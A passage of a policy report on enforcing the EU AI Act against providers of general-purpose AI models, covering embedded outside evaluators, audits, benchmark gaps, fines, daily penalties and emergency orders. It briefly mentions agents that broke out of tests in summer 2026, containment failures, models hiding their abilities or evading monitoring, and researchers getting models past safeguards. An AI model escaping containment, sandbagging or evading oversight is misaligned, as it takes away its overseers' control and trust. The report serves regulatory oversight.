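| Anthropic, METR | Six people, ongoing | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto; redactions in narrow categories |
| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two reports; redactions of confidential information |
| OpenAI, METR | Not given | Model versions and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Independent; OpenAI can redact and ask for delays |
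| OpenAI, Transluce | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected safety tests and past transcripts | Redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI, Goodfire | Not given | Internal workings of models in training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some public findings |

Anthropic gives METR much more freedom than OpenAI gives any of its evaluators. METR's team has company laptops and office space, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic can redact material including customer data, legally privileged material and information about the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic also works with SecureBio,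 which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, but its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Apollo Research can speak freely only to OpenAI employees whom the company has approved. Its evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

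Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's, that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and that OpenAI decides on any request for more access. Transluce can, however, publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its own limits as essential. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), by 4 December Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the project, which might prevent it from reaching a conclusion.

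The rules on publication matter as much as access. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can redact the evidence behind a finding, but it cannot redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip but also lets it withhold confirmation of an embarrassing fact, though Apollo may report that OpenAI refused.

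The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is more serious, because a company's most capable model is often one it has not released. The full report will go only to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The AI Office could request that report from OpenAI under Article 91, and should request the full report of every outside assessment. Even if the Act does not cover unreleased models, the report would help the Office check the framework OpenAI applies to its released ones.

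In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A short delay is sensible when a report describes a way round a safeguard, but without a fixed limit, a company can keep asking for more time.

Payment varies too. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI, which provides only computing, equipment and workspace. METR has said in the past that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it accepts free access and computing credits. Goodfire is closer to a supplier. OpenAI's own researchers are the main readers of its work, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer,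 but the AI Office should not treat it as an independent check.

Even limited access has produced results. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the catastrophic risks of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, and expected the company to revise its public report afterwards. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Meta took part even though it has not signed the Code, so a company that refuses to sign may still accept outside scrutiny.

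All of this still depends on the companies' goodwill. None of the four OpenAI groups can extend its own access, and Anthropic could end METR's access.

### A compulsory yearly audit

A legal duty would stop companies from withdrawing access whenever an assessment went badly. Charnock and colleagues point to SB 315, a 2026 Illinois measure that requires large AI developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its safety rules. In Europe, the closest equivalent for GPAI models is the Code's general call for outside assurance "as appropriate". Making audits compulsory would require amending the Act, although the next version of the Code could ask signatories for an audit.

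The EU already requires yearly audits under Article 37 of the DSA. The largest platforms and search engines must hire an independent auditor at their own expense and give it access to their data and premises. The auditor assesses whether the company meets each of its duties and gives an overall opinion: positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is wholly positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the company has a month to adopt them or explain why it will not. The company then publishes the audit report and its response, leaving out confidential information.

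The platforms published their first reports in late November 2024. The duty-by-duty format was valuable because it gave the Commission and the public a written list of weaknesses that each platform had to answer. But the quality of an audit depends on the auditor's benchmarks, and many DSA duties use words such as "timely" without giving a number. The Commission's detailed rules require a platform to give its auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the first audits relied heavily on these. If a platform has decided that "timely" means within a week, an auditor can confirm that it acts within a week without asking whether a week is too long.

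Some auditors in the first round also declined to give a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. They understandably did not want to prejudge a legal case, but this left gaps where outside evidence would have been most useful.

To protect auditors' independence, the DSA sensibly bars them from selling the platform related services in the year before or after the audit, working for it for more than ten years in a row, or accepting a fee that depends on the result. But the platform still chooses the auditor and can choose another one next time, which is the most basic form of dependence. Large accountancy firms carried out most of the first audits. They have enough other clients to survive losing any one platform, but little reason to become known for harsh opinions. In a market of about ten leading AI companies, a specialist firm that lost one client might lose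 a tenth of its income.

Copying Article 37 of the DSA for AI audits would repeat the problem with vague standards, because Article 55 of the AI Act is even less precise than most of the DSA. An auditor who asked whether a company had "adequate" cybersecurity would have to use the company's own definition. The Safety and Security Framework is a better starting point because it contains specific promises. An auditor can check whether the company tested the version it released, how many alarms its staff reviewed, and whether anyone closed the gaps that earlier evaluators found.

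The AI Office should write a short list of compulsory questions so that companies can't choose only the easy ones. An auditor with access to the system logs could, for example, check whether the lists of containment failures that the Office requested from OpenAI and Anthropic are complete. Charnock and colleagues go further and recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. The leading companies release models so often that a yearly report may describe safeguards that no longer exist. A yearly audit with a follow-up after any serious incident would still be a reasonable first step, and would cost far less.

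Companies might still treat the audit as paperwork. This would be harder if the auditor could choose which records to sample without notice and had to report how the company responded to last year's recommendations.

### Whether benchmarks measure the regulated risks

Evaluators could also measure the wrong things. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined in *Bench-2-CoP* whether well-known public benchmarks cover the risks listed in the Code. They reviewed documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which tests developers used, then selected six benchmarks containing 194,955 questions. One of the six, Humanity's Last Exam, was a newer test that did not appear in those documents.

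The researchers sorted the questions into the Code's 13 model capabilities (things a model can do) and nine propensities (things it tends to do). Experts first classified a sample of 597 questions by hand. The researchers then compared three AI models' classifications with the experts' and used the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify the rest. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

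On average, 61.6% of each benchmark's relevant questions tested a model's tendency to make things up, and 31.2% tested for unreliable performance. A question could count towards more than one category. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

| Systemic risk in the Code | Questions related to it | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
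| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 0.8% |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% |

Even these figures overstate the benchmarks' coverage. Of the 844 questions on loss of control, 813 concern misalignment with human intentions, and most of those test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. Only 31 questions address other aspects of loss of control. The high figure for manipulation comes mainly from questions about factual errors and social bias, and only 642 questions test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive.

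The study also has weaknesses in the other direction. It leaves out coding benchmarks, some of which are relevant to cyberattacks, and a SecureBio test that OpenAI and Anthropic both used. The number of questions is a poor measure of quality, since 30 difficult tasks in a realistic computer network may test hacking ability better than 30,000 multiple-choice questions. The sample of 597 questions probably contained few or no examples of the rarest categories, so the agreement scores are weak evidence of how well Gemini would have recognised them. The zeros are still believable, because most of these benchmarks are written exams, which are poorly suited to testing whether a model can escape from a computer.

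The study is a good argument against letting companies prove compliance with standard benchmark scores. Levy and Perl cite another reason for caution, which is that small changes in the wording of harmful requests can make leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5–20% of the time. These findings are not an argument against outside evaluation in general, since Apollo and METR both study whether models work against their developers or evade monitoring, which are among the behaviours the six benchmarks omit.

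Weak public benchmarks also affect the exception for similarly safe models, which requires a company to compare the two models' benchmark scores. If no benchmark measures whether a model can evade oversight, equal scores are not evidence that the two models are equally safe in that respect. The AI Office could publish a list of acceptable benchmarks for each systemic risk and, where none is adequate, require an outside evaluation before a company may use the exception.

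### Finding and accrediting enough evaluators

There are too few evaluators today, but a rough calculation suggests the shortage is manageable. Suppose that 30 models a year each need four evaluations, one for each systemic risk in the Code, and that each evaluation takes five people 20 working days. That makes 12,000 staff-days a year, or full-time work for about 55 people. If 20 of the models qualify for the exception for similarly safe models, 18 people would be enough. Auditing ten companies a year would take about 20 more people if each audit were as large as Apollo's project, which took six people four months.

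A few dozen people is a small workforce for an industry the size of AI, even if it is large for a field in which the same few groups keep appearing. METR, for example, is working at both Anthropic and OpenAI. A legal duty to undergo outside evaluation would lead to either long queues or a rush of inexperienced firms if it took effect immediately. Parliament and the Council could phase it in, starting with the companies whose models have caused serious incidents.

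In the meantime, the EU could help the field grow. Uuk has suggested training programmes, dedicated funding for independent evaluation organisations, regular meetings where evaluators share methods, and a public register of evaluators who have worked with the AI Office. He made these proposals about the experts the Commission appoints, but the companies would choose evaluators from largely the same group.

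A register could develop into a system of accreditation, in which only approved evaluators would count under the Code. Accountancy firms, which are good at applications, might then get approval easily while a group of six excellent researchers might not. A practical test would be fairer than a long form. The AI Office could give each applicant a model in which it has hidden a flaw and see whether the applicant finds it. Accreditation should cover particular risks, since a team that is very good at cybersecurity may know nothing about biological viruses.

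Accredited evaluators would also need common working conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published AEF-1, a standard on minimum operating conditions, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. The AI Office could ask for the same disclosure in every Model Report, which would make it much easier to tell a serious evaluation from one that consisted only of a week of prompting through an API.

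Companies worry that more evaluators will mean more leaks. Embedding evaluators reduces part of this risk, because the model stays on the company's computers and guards can control who enters the room. But evaluators who work in the building may overhear unrelated information. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting them, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take out of the building, and making them wait before joining a competitor. Banks and nuclear plants already accept inspectors on similar terms. The security risk justifies these precautions but does not justify keeping evaluators out, especially when the companies already give thousands of their own employees similar access.

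### Who chooses and pays

Even a highly skilled evaluator may go easy on a company that chose it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not a meaningful check. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the standards for accountants would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

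The criticism of revocable access is right, and only a legal duty would fully address it. The point about social ties is harder to act on, because almost everyone able to assess these models knows people who build them. A rule that excluded friends and former housemates might leave nobody qualified. METR's published work also counts in its favour. According to NPR, its recent report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research alarmed many people in the field, and an evaluator unwilling to upset the company would be unlikely to publish such a report. But one evaluator's good record does not make the arrangement safe, because another company could choose a more compliant evaluator.

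Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The EU's medicines agency is stricter about past employment. Uuk notes that it restricts experts who have worked in the drug industry within the previous three years. Three years would be too long for AI at the moment, but a company should at least have to disclose an evaluator's ties in its Model Report.

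A pooled fund would address the problem of who pays evaluators more directly. Each provider would pay a fixed amount into the fund, and an independent body would pay the evaluators. At an assumed €1,500 a day, the 55 evaluators and 20 auditors in the calculation above would cost about €25 million a year, or €2.5 million for each of ten providers, before computing costs. Contributions could depend on turnover, like a supervisory fee. The fund would also help nonprofits such as Transluce, which refuse company money and would otherwise have to rely on donors.

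A fund helps much less if the company still picks the evaluator, because an evaluator that displeased the company could still lose work. But if the fund made every choice, it might send a team that knew little about the model, and companies could blame it for delaying a release. As a compromise, the company could choose from the accredited evaluators most of the time, while the fund chose for the yearly audit and for any evaluation after a serious incident. The company could object to the fund's choice because of a conflict of interest, but not because the evaluator had a reputation for being difficult. This would cost no more than the present system, and an evaluator the company had not chosen would examine the most important evidence.

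### Protecting researchers who test without an invitation

Some of the most useful testers will never have a contract with the company. A university researcher with an ordinary subscription might discover how to get a model to explain the synthesis of a nerve agent. The discovery would help the company, but the researcher may have broken its terms of service, and the company could close the account or sue. In a related field, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its research into hate speech on the platform. A Californian court dismissed the case the following year.

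Signatories to the Code already promise not to retaliate, by legal or technical means, against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing their findings. To be protected, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings to threaten anyone, and they must follow the company's disclosure policy. That policy may delay publication by at most 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase a systemic risk. The same limit would work well for embedded evaluators, who currently have to negotiate their own limit.

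This promise does not bind companies that have not signed the chapter, such as Meta, and a researcher would find it difficult to enforce in court. An amendment could turn it into a right that applies to all providers of GPAI models with systemic risk, keeping the Code's conditions. The right would not protect researchers from prosecution under national hacking laws, which each member state would have to change. It should not cover someone who publishes a working method for bypassing a biological safeguard before the company has had a chance to fix the safeguard. Protection from account closures and lawsuits would be enough for most researchers, since few of them need to break into anything to show that a model gives dangerous answers.

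## Fines, daily penalties and emergency orders

An outside evaluator can tell a company that its safeguards are weak but cannot make it fix them. The Commission can request a correction and fine a company that refuses. But its powers over GPAI models are narrower than those it received over AI systems in July 2026. Periodic penalty payments and interim measures, two tools it might use, may have no sound basis in the Act.

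### What the Commission can fine

The European Commission's *Article 101*, which shows the text after the July amendments, sets the maximum fine for a provider of a GPAI model at 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may impose a fine if the provider intentionally or negligently:

- broke the relevant rules of the Act;
- ignored a request for information, or gave an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer;
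- failed to carry out a measure that the Commission requested under Article 93;
- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. Below that, the limit is €15 million, which could ruin a small company. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of it. Article 99, which covers fines for AI systems, limits fines for small companies to the lower of the percentage and the fixed amount, but Article 101, which covers general-purpose models, makes no such exception. The Commission must keep every fine proportionate, so it is unlikely to fine a start-up that much.

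Article 101 mentions only the provider's turnover, but the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11 understanding fines under the AI Act* refers to the turnover of the whole group. Freshfields' reading is probably right, since EU competition law treats a parent company and the subsidiaries it controls as one business. If only the provider's turnover counted, a group could limit its fines by putting its AI research into a subsidiary with little revenue.

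The requirement of intent or negligence will matter most for Article 55, which requires state-of-the-art testing without naming any tests. A company that ran the tests most specialists recommended and missed a danger nobody had thought of was probably not negligent, but a company whose own staff warned that the tests were too easy probably was. The Commission will therefore need internal messages as well as test results. The Code of Practice also helps the Commission, because a signatory that skips a step it promised to take can hardly claim it didn't know about that step.

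Article 101 does not set a scale of fines for particular breaches. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, along with any commitments the company made. The company can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the EU, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Court rarely increases fines in competition cases, but the possibility makes a speculative appeal slightly riskier.

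Under Article 101, the maximum fine is the same for giving the Commission a misleading answer as for testing a model badly. This is sensible, because the Commission depends heavily on what companies tell it. Some guides to the Act wrongly give a lower maximum, 1% or €7.5 million, for model providers that give the Commission false information. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) shows that this figure comes from Article 99(5), which covers false information given to national authorities and to notified bodies, the organisations that certify high-risk systems. The summary in INNOQ's *Article 100*, part of an unofficial online edition of the Act, gives too high a maximum for withholding information, €30 million or 7%.

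### Stronger powers over AI systems

In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI gave the AI Office a longer list of powers in Articles 75a to 75d (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). These powers apply to the AI systems that the Office now supervises, such as ChatGPT, with exceptions including medical devices and systems for critical infrastructure.

| Power | AI systems under the AI Office | GPAI models |
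|---|---|---|
| Inspect offices in the EU and question staff there | Yes | No express power |
| Order a company to keep data and documents | Yes | No express power |
| Make a company's commitments binding | For any relevant duty | Only for measures against systemic risk |
| Maximum fine for most breaches | 3% or €15 million | 3% or €15 million |
| Maximum fine for false information | 1% or €7.5 million | 3% or €15 million |
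| Periodic penalty payments | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | No clear power |
| Recover the cost of enforcement from a company that broke the rules | Yes | No express power |
| Publish decisions on fines and commitments | Compulsory | Not compulsory |

Oddly, OpenAI could be fined up to 3% of its turnover for giving the AI Office false information about the model behind ChatGPT, but only up to 1% for doing so about ChatGPT itself.

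During an inspection, officials may copy records, seal rooms and ask staff for explanations. If the company obstructs them, they may get help from the national police. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not decide whether the Office needs it. On-site inspections can only take place in the EU, so they would reveal less about a company that keeps its engineers and testing records in California. The Office may also inspect remotely, though.

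For incidents like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, the power to order companies to keep data may be the most important one the Commission lacks over models. A company might routinely delete its system logs after a few weeks. The Commission can request logs under Article 91, but it first has to know they exist, and fining the company for an incomplete answer will not recover deleted logs. An order to keep everything relevant to an incident would cost very little and could save months of argument.

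The power to recover costs would also be useful. At an assumed €1,500 a day, the 550 staff-days estimated earlier for a six-month investigation would come to €825,000. That is very little for a large AI company, but it could pay for several more officials for a year. Unlike an annual supervisory fee, cost recovery would bring in money only when the Office had shown that a company broke the rules.

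### Periodic penalty payments for model providers

Article 75c allows the AI Office to impose periodic penalty payments on companies that refuse to answer a binding request, submit to an inspection, correct a system or keep a binding commitment, among other things. The European Parliament and Council set the limit at 5% of "the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" per day. The sensible reading is 5% of average daily turnover. Read literally, the wording could mean 5% of a whole year's turnover every day, which would add up to the full year's turnover in 20 days.

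For GPAI models, Article 101 lists what the Commission must consider when setting "the fine or periodic penalty payment", but gives it power to impose only the fine. The Commission's Proceedings Regulation sets time limits for imposing and collecting periodic penalty payments, even though no EU rule clearly gives the Commission power to impose them on model providers.

Uuk pointed out the gap in April 2026. The DSA and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms, both specify when the Commission may impose such payments. He asked the Commission to do the same for models in the Proceedings Regulation, but the final version still doesn't specify this.

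The Commission was probably right not to try. Article 101(6) lets it adopt detailed procedures for cases that could end in a fine, which is unlikely to include creating another penalty. In July 2026, Parliament and the Council wrote a full set of rules on periodic penalty payments for AI systems but left Article 101 as it was. A court would find it hard to believe that they also meant model providers to face such payments, with no limit on the amount. The Commission could argue that Article 101's reference to periodic penalty payments would be pointless unless the power existed, but the reference looks more like a leftover from a draft or another law.

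Suppose Parliament and the Council extended the 5% limit to model providers. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion:

- the maximum fine is 0.03 × €10 billion = €300 million;
- the maximum periodic penalty payment is 0.05 × €10 billion ÷ 365, or about €1.37 million a day;
- the payments would equal the maximum fine after 219 days.

Daily penalties would take the same 219 days to add up to the maximum fine for any company with a turnover above €500 million, because 0.03 × 365 ÷ 0.05 = 219. For the start-up with a turnover of €50 million, they would take six years, because its maximum fine is €15 million.

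A month's refusal would cost the larger company about €41 million, not an enormous sum for its size. The payments would be useful mainly because they start soon and stop when the company complies. A manager deciding whether to hand over logs on Friday or the following month would know what the delay costs, whereas a fine might come years later. Article 75c also doesn't require the Office to prove intent or negligence before imposing periodic penalty payments.

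Daily penalties work best when the company can easily tell what it has to do, such as open an account for the Commission's testers or answer a specific question. They are a poor way to make a company solve a research problem. If nobody yet knows how to stop a model from hiding its abilities, a daily penalty will not produce a solution. An amendment should therefore tie the penalties to specific steps, including repairs that engineers know how to make.

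Until then, the Commission could fine a company for ignoring a request and fine it again for ignoring the next one. This would be slower, because each fine requires its own findings and hearing, and the company would object that the Commission was punishing it twice for the same refusal.

### Using system powers against a faulty model

Although OpenAI provides both ChatGPT and the model behind it, the AI Office can use its stronger powers over ChatGPT only to a limited extent when the model is at fault. *Article 88* refers to a separate set of powers for enforcing Chapter V, while Article 75a grants the stronger powers for supervising AI systems. If OpenAI tested its model badly, it would breach a duty concerning the model, so the Office could not use periodic penalty payments to make it test again.

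The answer changes if a flaw in the model also causes the system to break a rule. The Omnibus bans AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the provider has taken reasonable precautions. The European Parliament and Council list data cleaning and refusal training among the possible precautions, and a company applies both to the model. If the Office ordered a company to correct its image generator, the company might have to retrain the underlying model and would face periodic penalty payments until it did. The maximum fine is also higher for a banned practice, at 7% of turnover or €35 million.

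The agents that broke out of tests in summer 2026 are harder to regulate this way. The companies had not placed them on the market, a general coding agent is not usually a high-risk system, and the transparency rules for chatbots do not cover hacking.

An inspection of ChatGPT might also produce evidence about the model behind it. The Office may use information from an inspection only "for the purpose of this Regulation", which seems to include the rules on models. But in competition cases, EU courts have told the Commission to use documents only for the purpose of the inspection, though it may open a new inquiry into something it finds by chance. The Office would be safer sending a new request for the same documents under Article 91. If it used an inspection of ChatGPT as a pretext for investigating the model, it could lose the whole case.

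A company that only sells access to its model has no AI system for the Office to inspect. The Office can therefore have different powers over two companies with equally dangerous models because one of them also runs a chatbot. This is a good reason to extend the powers in Article 75a to providers of GPAI models with systemic risk, at least the powers to carry out inspections and order companies to keep data.

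### Higher fines or a better chance of detection

A company weighs the chance of being fined as well as the maximum fine, though calls for tougher enforcement often focus on the maximum. Suppose the Commission discovers 20% of breaches of a certain kind, can prove half of those, and fines the company in half of the cases it can prove. The chance of a fine is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5%.

The table applies this to the company with a turnover of €10 billion, assuming the Commission always imposes the maximum. The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of annual turnover.

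| Change | Chance of a fine | Fine | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | €300 million | €15 million |
| Maximum raised to 6% | 5% | €600 million | €30 million |
| Maximum raised to 7% | 5% | €700 million | €35 million |
| Commission discovers 60% of breaches | 15% | €300 million | €45 million |
| Maximum raised to 6% and 60% discovered | 15% | €600 million | €90 million |

If the company gains €40 million by skipping a month of safety tests, better detection would deter it, but neither increase in the maximum fine would.

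This depends on detection being poor. A regulator that already discovers 60% of breaches can increase that by at most two thirds, so doubling the fine would raise the expected penalty more. A higher fine might therefore be the better deterrent for visible breaches, such as a missing training summary, but the EU should improve detection first for hidden ones, such as careless containment during tests.

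Raising the maximum may also have less effect than the table suggests. If the Commission would fine the company only €50 million, doubling the maximum would not change the fine. Larger fines also give companies more reason to fight in court and governments more reason to object, which makes the Commission less likely to impose them. Fines also deter less when they come late. The Commission took about two years from opening a formal case to fine X under the DSA, and a fast-growing AI company might accept a fine that far off in exchange for growing faster now.

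A company may worry more about losing access to the EU market. If a fifth of the €10 billion comes from the EU, a ban on selling there would cost about €5.5 million a day in revenue. That is four times the maximum periodic penalty payment, and the total loss would exceed the maximum fine in 55 days.

### Requested measures and commitments

The Commission's power to take a model off the market comes from *Article 93* of the AI Act. The article only lets the Commission "request" measures, but refusing such a request is one of the four grounds for a fine. Cornelißen reported that the Commission's spokesperson mentioned this power in September, when he spoke of recalls in extreme cases.

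The Commission must evaluate a model before it can request better safeguards against a systemic risk. Oddly, it can request a recall, which is more drastic, without an evaluation, whenever that is "necessary and appropriate". In practice, a court would ask why a milder measure would not have worked, and the Commission would find that hard to answer without an evaluation.

Binding commitments do not require an evaluation. For example, OpenAI could promise during a structured dialogue to test its agents only on networks not connected to the internet, and to let an outside auditor check this monthly. The Commission would get a specific safeguard within weeks without having to settle whether the Act covers testing, and OpenAI would avoid a finding against it.

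Such a commitment is harder to enforce. Article 75c expressly allows fines and periodic penalty payments when a company breaks a commitment about an AI system, but Article 101, which covers general-purpose AI models, mentions earlier commitments only as a factor in setting a fine. The Commission could argue that breaking a commitment amounts to failing to comply with a measure it requested, but the company would reply that it had volunteered the measure. The Proceedings Regulation does let the Commission reopen a case if the company breaks its commitment, but the Commission would then have to start again, perhaps a year later.

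Unlike with AI systems, the Commission also doesn't have to publish commitments about models. It should publish them anyway, because an engineer who sees a test agent connect to the internet can't report a breach if she doesn't know that the provider promised to keep test agents offline.

### Interim measures and their legal basis

An evaluation, a dialogue and a formal request can take months. Article 5(3) of the Proceedings Regulation therefore allows the European Commission to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also make a "prima facie" finding of an infringement, meaning one that looks likely on a first examination of the evidence.

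CCIA Europe (2026) asked the Commission to remove the provision. It argued that the AI Act and the EU's general law on market surveillance allow interim measures only against AI systems, and that an implementing regulation cannot add powers to the law it implements. The Act's text gives this argument considerable support, because under Article 101(6) the Commission is to set procedures and safeguards for cases that may lead to a fine, and an order that stops sales before such a case has begun is neither a procedure nor a safeguard.

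The best argument that the Commission can issue emergency orders comes from competition law. In Camera Care (1980), the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures although the 1962 regulation then in force did not mention them, because an order to end an infringement might otherwise come too late to be of any use. The Commission could argue that its power to request a model's withdrawal implies a similar emergency power. But the omission from the AI Act is harder to explain as an oversight than the one in the 1962 regulation, because Parliament and the Council had included interim measures in the DSA in 2022, two years before they adopted the AI Act.

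Even if the Court accepted that the Commission could order interim measures, the penalty for disobeying one would be unclear. Article 101 lists no fine for this, whereas the DSA does. In an emergency, the Commission would therefore do better to request under Article 93 that the company restrict the model within a few days. Refusal would be a clear ground for a fine, and the company could not argue that the Commission had invented the power.

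CCIA Europe also complained that providers have no right to be heard before an interim measure. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because Article 94 of the Act gives model providers the same right to be heard that companies have under the market surveillance law. They normally get at least ten working days to respond before a measure is taken. If the matter is too urgent for that, they get a hearing as soon as possible afterwards. Still, the Commission could have avoided the complaint by adding a sentence to Article 5(3).

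If the provision stayed, CCIA Europe wanted to require the Commission to prove a "direct and immediate" risk. That condition would be reasonable for banning a model completely, but too strict for a smaller step, such as making a company switch off one feature while it fixes a weakness that criminals have not yet found.

Uuk wanted to widen the power instead, because a fault in one model can quickly reach many businesses and their customers. He asked the Commission to state explicitly that interim measures apply to models already on sale. The final text does not include this statement, but it probably covers those models, because the Act defines making a model available as supplying it, and a company that continues to sell access to a model is still supplying it.

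His second request matters more because Article 5(3) applies only "before opening proceedings", a limit Uuk called arbitrary. Under the DSA, the Commission can order interim measures during a case, but under the Proceedings Regulation it loses the clearest basis for such an order when it opens one, just as it should be starting to collect better evidence. Before opening formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, which Bloomberg reported it might do, the Commission should decide whether it needs any emergency restrictions.

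A short amendment to the Act would be better than the Commission deleting the words "before opening proceedings" from its own regulation, because the deletion would not settle whether Article 5(3) is lawful. The amendment could allow interim measures before and during a case, require each order to have an end date, guarantee a hearing and add a fine for disobeying an order. Article 5(3) sets no time limit on orders, so a "temporary" ban could in theory last as long as the Commission wanted.

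### Models that nobody can recall

An emergency order takes effect quickly when a model runs on the company's own servers. But if the company has published the model's weights, anyone who has downloaded them can keep using the model. The Commission can make the company remove the official download, stop hosting the model and warn its users, but it cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded. A corrected version helps only the users who install it.

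CCIA Europe is right that a recall could be technically unworkable for open-source models, but that does not justify exempting them from every measure. The European Parliament and Council took a sensible approach to the ban on sexual images. A company must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, including when it released the system as open source. For a GPAI model, that might mean ending distribution and delaying the next version until the company has fixed the problem.

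For these models, the best time to act is before release, but the legal basis is weakest then because most of the company's duties may not have begun. One possible basis is the duty to notify the Commission that a model will cross 10^25 FLOP. If a company finishes training such a model without notifying the Commission and announces that it will publish the weights within days, the Commission can plausibly allege an infringement and has good reason to act quickly.

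The Commission also has more reason to act on incomplete evidence than it would with a hosted model, because nobody can recall a dangerous model's weights once they are published, while delaying a safe release by 30 days sets the developer and its users back a month. But delaying every doubtful release would most hurt smaller developers, including European ones, that publish weights to compete with richer companies. A fair compromise would be an order that expires after 30 days unless the AI Office's own tests have found a serious problem. The Office would need evaluators ready to start on the first day.

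### Businesses that depend on a model

Hosted models present the opposite problem, because an order can take effect before customers have found a replacement. A hospital's record-keeping software and a small firm's accounting program might stop working on the same afternoon. If 2,000 businesses, most of which had done nothing wrong, each lost €5,000 a day, their combined loss would be €10 million a day, nearly twice what the provider lost in the earlier example.

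CCIA Europe cited this dependence to argue against interim measures. But the same businesses also suffer when the Commission leaves a faulty model on the market, as Uuk's argument for interim measures implies. For example, if a model can leak customers' files, an accountancy firm may prefer to go without it for a few days.

The Commission can reduce the damage by narrowing its orders. It could make the provider disable the feature that lets agents act on the internet but leave ordinary text generation running. It could stop sales to new customers, or have the provider move everyone to the previous version of the model if that version doesn't have the same fault. If the risk is low enough to wait, it could also give businesses two weeks to switch. It should immediately suspend the whole model only if none of these measures would contain the risk.

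The AI Office could ask each provider of a GPAI model with systemic risk to explain in advance how it would withdraw the model safely, which features it could turn off separately and how it would warn its customers. The Commission would then not have to work this out during an emergency, when the provider has a strong incentive to claim that switching anything off would cause serious harm.

### Rights of defence and time limits

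Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The draft had allowed 14 days, and CCIA Europe had asked for four weeks, or up to two months in complex cases. The Commission can grant more time if the company gives good reasons. The reply may not exceed 50 pages, excluding supporting evidence.

The company can also see the evidence. Its staff get the documents mentioned in the findings, with other people's secrets removed. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the whole unredacted file, except the authorities' internal papers, but may not pass on what they learn. This matters in a small industry, where the file on one company may contain its competitors' information.

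The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the breach or, if the breach continues, from when it ends. The five years restart if the Commission requests information or access to a model, issues an invitation to a structured dialogue or opens a case, up to a total of ten years. CCIA Europe wanted these steps to pause the period instead, but the Commission kept the restart. The period does pause while a court is considering the Commission's decision. The Commission then has another five years to collect the fine.

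On 12 October 2026 the Commission published similar draft rules for its new powers over AI systems. According to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), outside advisers would read the evidence on the company's behalf, and six kinds of investigative step would restart the five-year period for fines, again with a limit of ten years. The consultation closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year.

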